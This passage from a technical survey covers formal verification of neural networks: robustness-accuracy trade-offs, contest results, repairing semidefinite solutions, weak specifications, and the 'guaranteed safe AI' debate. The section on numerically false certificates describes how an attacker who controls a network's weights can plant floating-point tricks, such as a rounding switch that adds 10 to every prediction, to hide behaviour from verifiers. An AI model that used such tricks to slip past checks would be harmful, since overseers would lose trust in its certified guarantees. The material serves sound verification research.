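Ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers label well over 90 per cent of images correctly, so robustness at 8/255 comes with a drop of more than 30 points in accuracy. At 2/255, the wide network has lower certified accuracy but could be more robust, because the verifier left so many of that network's problems undecided.

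Progress since 2022 has been uneven. At the smaller radius, the new CIFAR-10 networks score 5.5 points above the best relaxation-based results that Li and colleagues had collected by then. At the larger radius, they gain only half a point and remain below the earlier networks built from ℓ∞-distance neurons.

Regression networks can pay in accuracy too, as the larger one-step error of Qin and colleagues' more verifiable pendulum network showed.

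### Certificates that are numerically false

Proofs about networks usually assume exact real numbers, but computers round. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) shows, on robust networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, that rounding can invalidate a verifier's guarantee. Rounding can also make CROWN return wrong results if an attacker can change the architecture or weights. In 2021, Zombori and colleagues misled a complete verifier by exploiting numerical errors in its mixed-integer solver.

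*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows that more careful arithmetic in the verifier does not fully solve the problem. The deployed network also rounds, so its result depends on the precision and the order of the additions. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, so evaluating 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right gives 0, whereas in double precision it gives 1.

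An attacker can exploit this difference by adding 10(1 − s) to the output of a regression network, where s is the computed value of that sum. In exact arithmetic s is 1, so the added term is zero and a verifier can correctly certify the network as written, but in single precision s is 0 and the term adds 10 to every prediction. Szász and colleagues built classifiers in which features of the computing environment trigger hidden behaviour, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable.

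That attack requires control of the weights, so it mainly threatens users who obtain networks from others. Kaulen and colleagues also found accidental differences, where counterexamples violated a property on one machine but not on another. They therefore scored the 2025 contest twice, once strictly and once accepting counterexamples that missed the violation by up to 10⁻⁶. The table gives the number of incorrect results, including missing counterexamples.

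| Tool | Strict check | With tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |

SobolBox is unsound by design because it infers that a property holds from a search over sampled outputs. For the other tools, the second column overstates the errors. Ladner and colleagues point out that a tolerance changes the problem, so one tool can correctly prove the original property while another finds a counterexample to the relaxed one. In 2026 the organisers still gave full points for counterexamples whose output was within 10⁻⁴ of a violation, but no longer used such counterexamples to penalise tools that claimed a proof.

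A practical safeguard is to prove the property with a margin larger than the rounding error. By a textbook result, adding n numbers in any order causes an error of at most about (n − 1)u times the sum of their absolute values, where u is 2⁻²⁴ in single precision. For 1,000 terms whose absolute values sum to 100, this limit is 0.006. For the attacker's switch it is 4, which is large enough to show that s could be 0 instead of 1. These error limits accumulate through the layers, so in a deep network they could make the final bound too loose.

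Fixed-point arithmetic, which stores numbers with a fixed number of digits after the point, is another option because its rounding error is easier to bound. Lipschitz certificates must also account for rounding error, and *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses this problem. In the longer term, Kaulen and colleagues want to require verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check.

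### Repairing an approximate semidefinite solution

A semidefinite solver stops when its conditions hold to within a tolerance, so its multipliers may violate the matrix inequality slightly. As in Dathathri and colleagues' method, multipliers of the right sign still lead to a valid bound if the activations are bounded. For the specification cᵀf(x) ≤ h in DeepSDP:

1. Set any multiplier to zero if it should be nonnegative but came out negative.
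2. Rebuild the matrix M and compute an upper limit η on its largest eigenvalue, with an allowance for rounding. If η is zero or less, the original proof holds.
3. Otherwise, use the bounds on the inputs and neurons to find a number R² that the squared length of the vector v never exceeds on a true run.
4. On a true run, vᵀMv is then at most ηR² instead of 0. Since the specification enters M as 2(cᵀf(x) − h), this proves cᵀf(x) ≤ h + ηR²/2.

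The hand proof of f(x) ≤ 2.414 for the example network used a weight of 0.354 on the constraint 1 − x2² ≥ 0. Suppose a solver returns 0.353 instead. The terms in x2 and d = y1 − y2 then form a matrix with a positive eigenvalue of about 0.00025. Because |x2| ≤ 1 and |d| ≤ 2, x2² + d² is at most 5, so these terms add at most 0.00125. The corrected bound is 2.415, which still proves f(x) ≤ 2.5.

A global Lipschitz bound applies to all inputs, so no input set bounds v. With one hidden layer, however, the change in the neurons' outputs is at most ‖W₀‖ times the change in the input. If LipSDP returns ρ and the largest eigenvalue is η > 0, then √(ρ + η(1 + ‖W₀‖²)) is a valid Lipschitz constant.

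### Bounds that carry no information

A rigorous bound can still be too loose to be useful. Suppose a network's correct outputs range from 0 to 100 and the certified interval around one prediction is [−60, 190]. This interval contains every correct output, so it rules out nothing the user considered possible. Clipping it to [0, 100] only gives back the whole range. Reporting the interval's width as a fraction of the normal output range makes this problem easier to spot. Here the fraction is 2.5 before clipping and 1 after, and a value near or above 1 means that the certificate is uninformative.

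### True certificates for the wrong property

A stable prediction can still be wrong. Certifying correctness would require knowing the true answer at run time, and Brau and colleagues write that no current approach comes close to this. A certificate therefore cannot replace measuring accuracy on new test data.

A small norm ball also excludes many ordinary changes. Brightening an image by 10 per cent of the pixel range moves it 0.1 from the original in the ℓ∞ norm, more than three times the common radius of 8/255. Shifting an image by one pixel can turn a black pixel at a sharp edge white, a distance of 1, although a person would hardly notice the shift. Fog, rotation or a new scene may also put an image far outside the region that the certificate covers.

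The specification may also omit the outcome that matters. For example, requiring every label to stay fixed ignores that some mistakes are worse than others, a difference Qin and colleagues accounted for in their semantic specification.

The contest's safeNLP benchmark shows how much of a system a proof can leave out. A language model first turns each sentence into a vector, and a small classifier then labels the vector. In one of the benchmark's two tasks, the classifier must recognise users who ask whether they are talking to a robot. For each such sentence, the designers generated paraphrases and misspellings and took the smallest box containing their vectors. The verifier must prove that every point in the box gets the right label. This proof covers only the classifier inside that box, not the language model, a paraphrase whose vector falls outside, or the chatbot's reply.

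### Input sets built from realistic changes

The limits of norm balls are not limits of verification in general, because the input set can follow a transformation instead. A simple model of fog mixes the image x0 with a uniform grey image g:

x = (1 − t)·x0 + t·g, with 0 ≤ t ≤ 0.3.

This is linear in t, so we can add it to the front of the network as an extra layer. The verifier then has a single input, t, and can split its range finely. Rotation also has one parameter, the angle, but the pixels depend on it nonlinearly and need their own relaxation.

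Converting a realistic change into a pixel box can lose this advantage. The contest's MetaRoom benchmark models small camera movements in a room, each described by a single parameter. The verifier receives a 5,376-dimensional box bounded by the lowest and highest value of each pixel during the movement. Most images in the box match no camera position. The movements are also tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees.

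When no formula describes a change to an image, a generative model can learn it from data. In *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022) train a network G that turns an image x and a short code z into an altered version of x. They join G to the classifier and verify the label for every code within a chosen distance of zero. Their models cover changes in scale, brightness, contrast and blur for digits, and brightness and fog for CIFAR-10.

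Image generators often end in a sigmoid, which a verifier cannot split into on and off states. Wu and colleagues start with a coarse relaxation of the sigmoid. If it allows a counterexample that the real network cannot produce, they tighten the relaxation only around that point and try again. Classifiers trained to withstand the image changes these generators produce had much higher certified robustness to them.

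The team acknowledges that the guarantee is only as good as the generator. Looking at a counterexample shows whether the classifier failed or the generator produced an unrealistic image, but there is no such check for a successful proof. According to theory cited in the paper, if the generator trains well, most real altered images lie within a small distance β of one it can produce. For regression, a Lipschitz constant could extend the guarantee to those real images. If the relaxation proves a tolerance τ on the generated images and the network has Lipschitz constant L, the output on those real images stays within τ + Lβ.

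### The largest networks with certificates

These results from 2025 and 2026, listed with the inputs that vary and the property, give an idea of current limits:

| Network | Size | What varies | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image generator with distance estimator, some versions with a vision transformer | Up to 68 million parameters | 5 inputs | Predicted distance matches the requested one | Two tools settled 20 of 21 problems |
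| CIFAR-100 residual networks | 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters | All 3,072 pixel values | Label unchanged | α,β-CROWN proved 127 of 200 problems |
| Vision transformers for CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 parameters | All 3,072 pixel values, by up to 1/255 | Label unchanged | α,β-CROWN settled at least a dozen of 200 problems |
| 1-Lipschitz version of DeepLabV3 | Images of 1024 by 1024 pixels | All pixels, ℓ2 radius 0.1 | Share of correctly labelled pixels | About 82 per cent certified |

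The figure for the vision transformers is a minimum inferred from the contest's totals. α,β-CROWN left 209 of the 3,373 main-track problems open, and 22 of these came from the certified-training benchmark. It therefore left at most 187 of the 200 transformer problems open and settled at least 13. The designers had already removed most problems with a findable counterexample, so it probably settled these with proofs rather than with counterexamples.

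These transformers are also simpler than those in common use. They have fewer layers and attention heads, and they replace layer normalisation with batch normalisation, which is easier to verify. They label only about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly.

The 18 problems for VGG-16, the contest's largest network, allow changes to anywhere from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. *Position* (2025) argues that certified robustness does not yet imply model security, and adds that until very recently certification methods supported few kinds of architecture.

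### Could formal proofs assure advanced AI?

In 2024, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues proposed "guaranteed safe AI", an approach that aims to give powerful AI systems quantitative safety guarantees. It has three parts: a world model that describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that model.

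Supporters argue that testing cannot rule out rare or deliberately hidden failures. They also point out that a proof need not cover every weight of a large network. An untrusted AI could propose a plan or a controller together with a proof, and a small, trusted program could check the proof. Neural control already separates proposing from checking. A Lyapunov function can come from any training procedure, because the guarantee depends only on the later check. AI could also reduce the labour of building verifiers, as it did for Vibecheck, the contest's runner-up.

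Critics doubt that the method can extend from small machines to open-ended systems. Large language models have hundreds of billions of parameters, over a million times as many as the vision transformers in the table. Checking only their outputs avoids that obstacle, but it makes the world model more important, because the proof then has to show what a plan would do to people, institutions and other computers, none of which follow known equations. The two-stage method described earlier did not produce a Lyapunov proof even for a simulated quadrotor with twelve state variables and known equations. The attacks by Szász and colleagues are a further objection, because they show that a proof about the mathematical network may not hold for the program that runs.

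A partial answer is to guarantee only components with clear boundaries, such as a controller that keeps a machine inside a safe region whatever commands it receives from a larger AI system. The contest's control benchmarks are early versions of this. This approach would not help with harms that arise through conversation or persuasion, which have no agreed mathematical definition. A pendulum's energy law can be written in one line, but the available specification for harmful medical advice, safeNLP's other task, is a set of boxes in a 30-dimensional space of sentence vectors.
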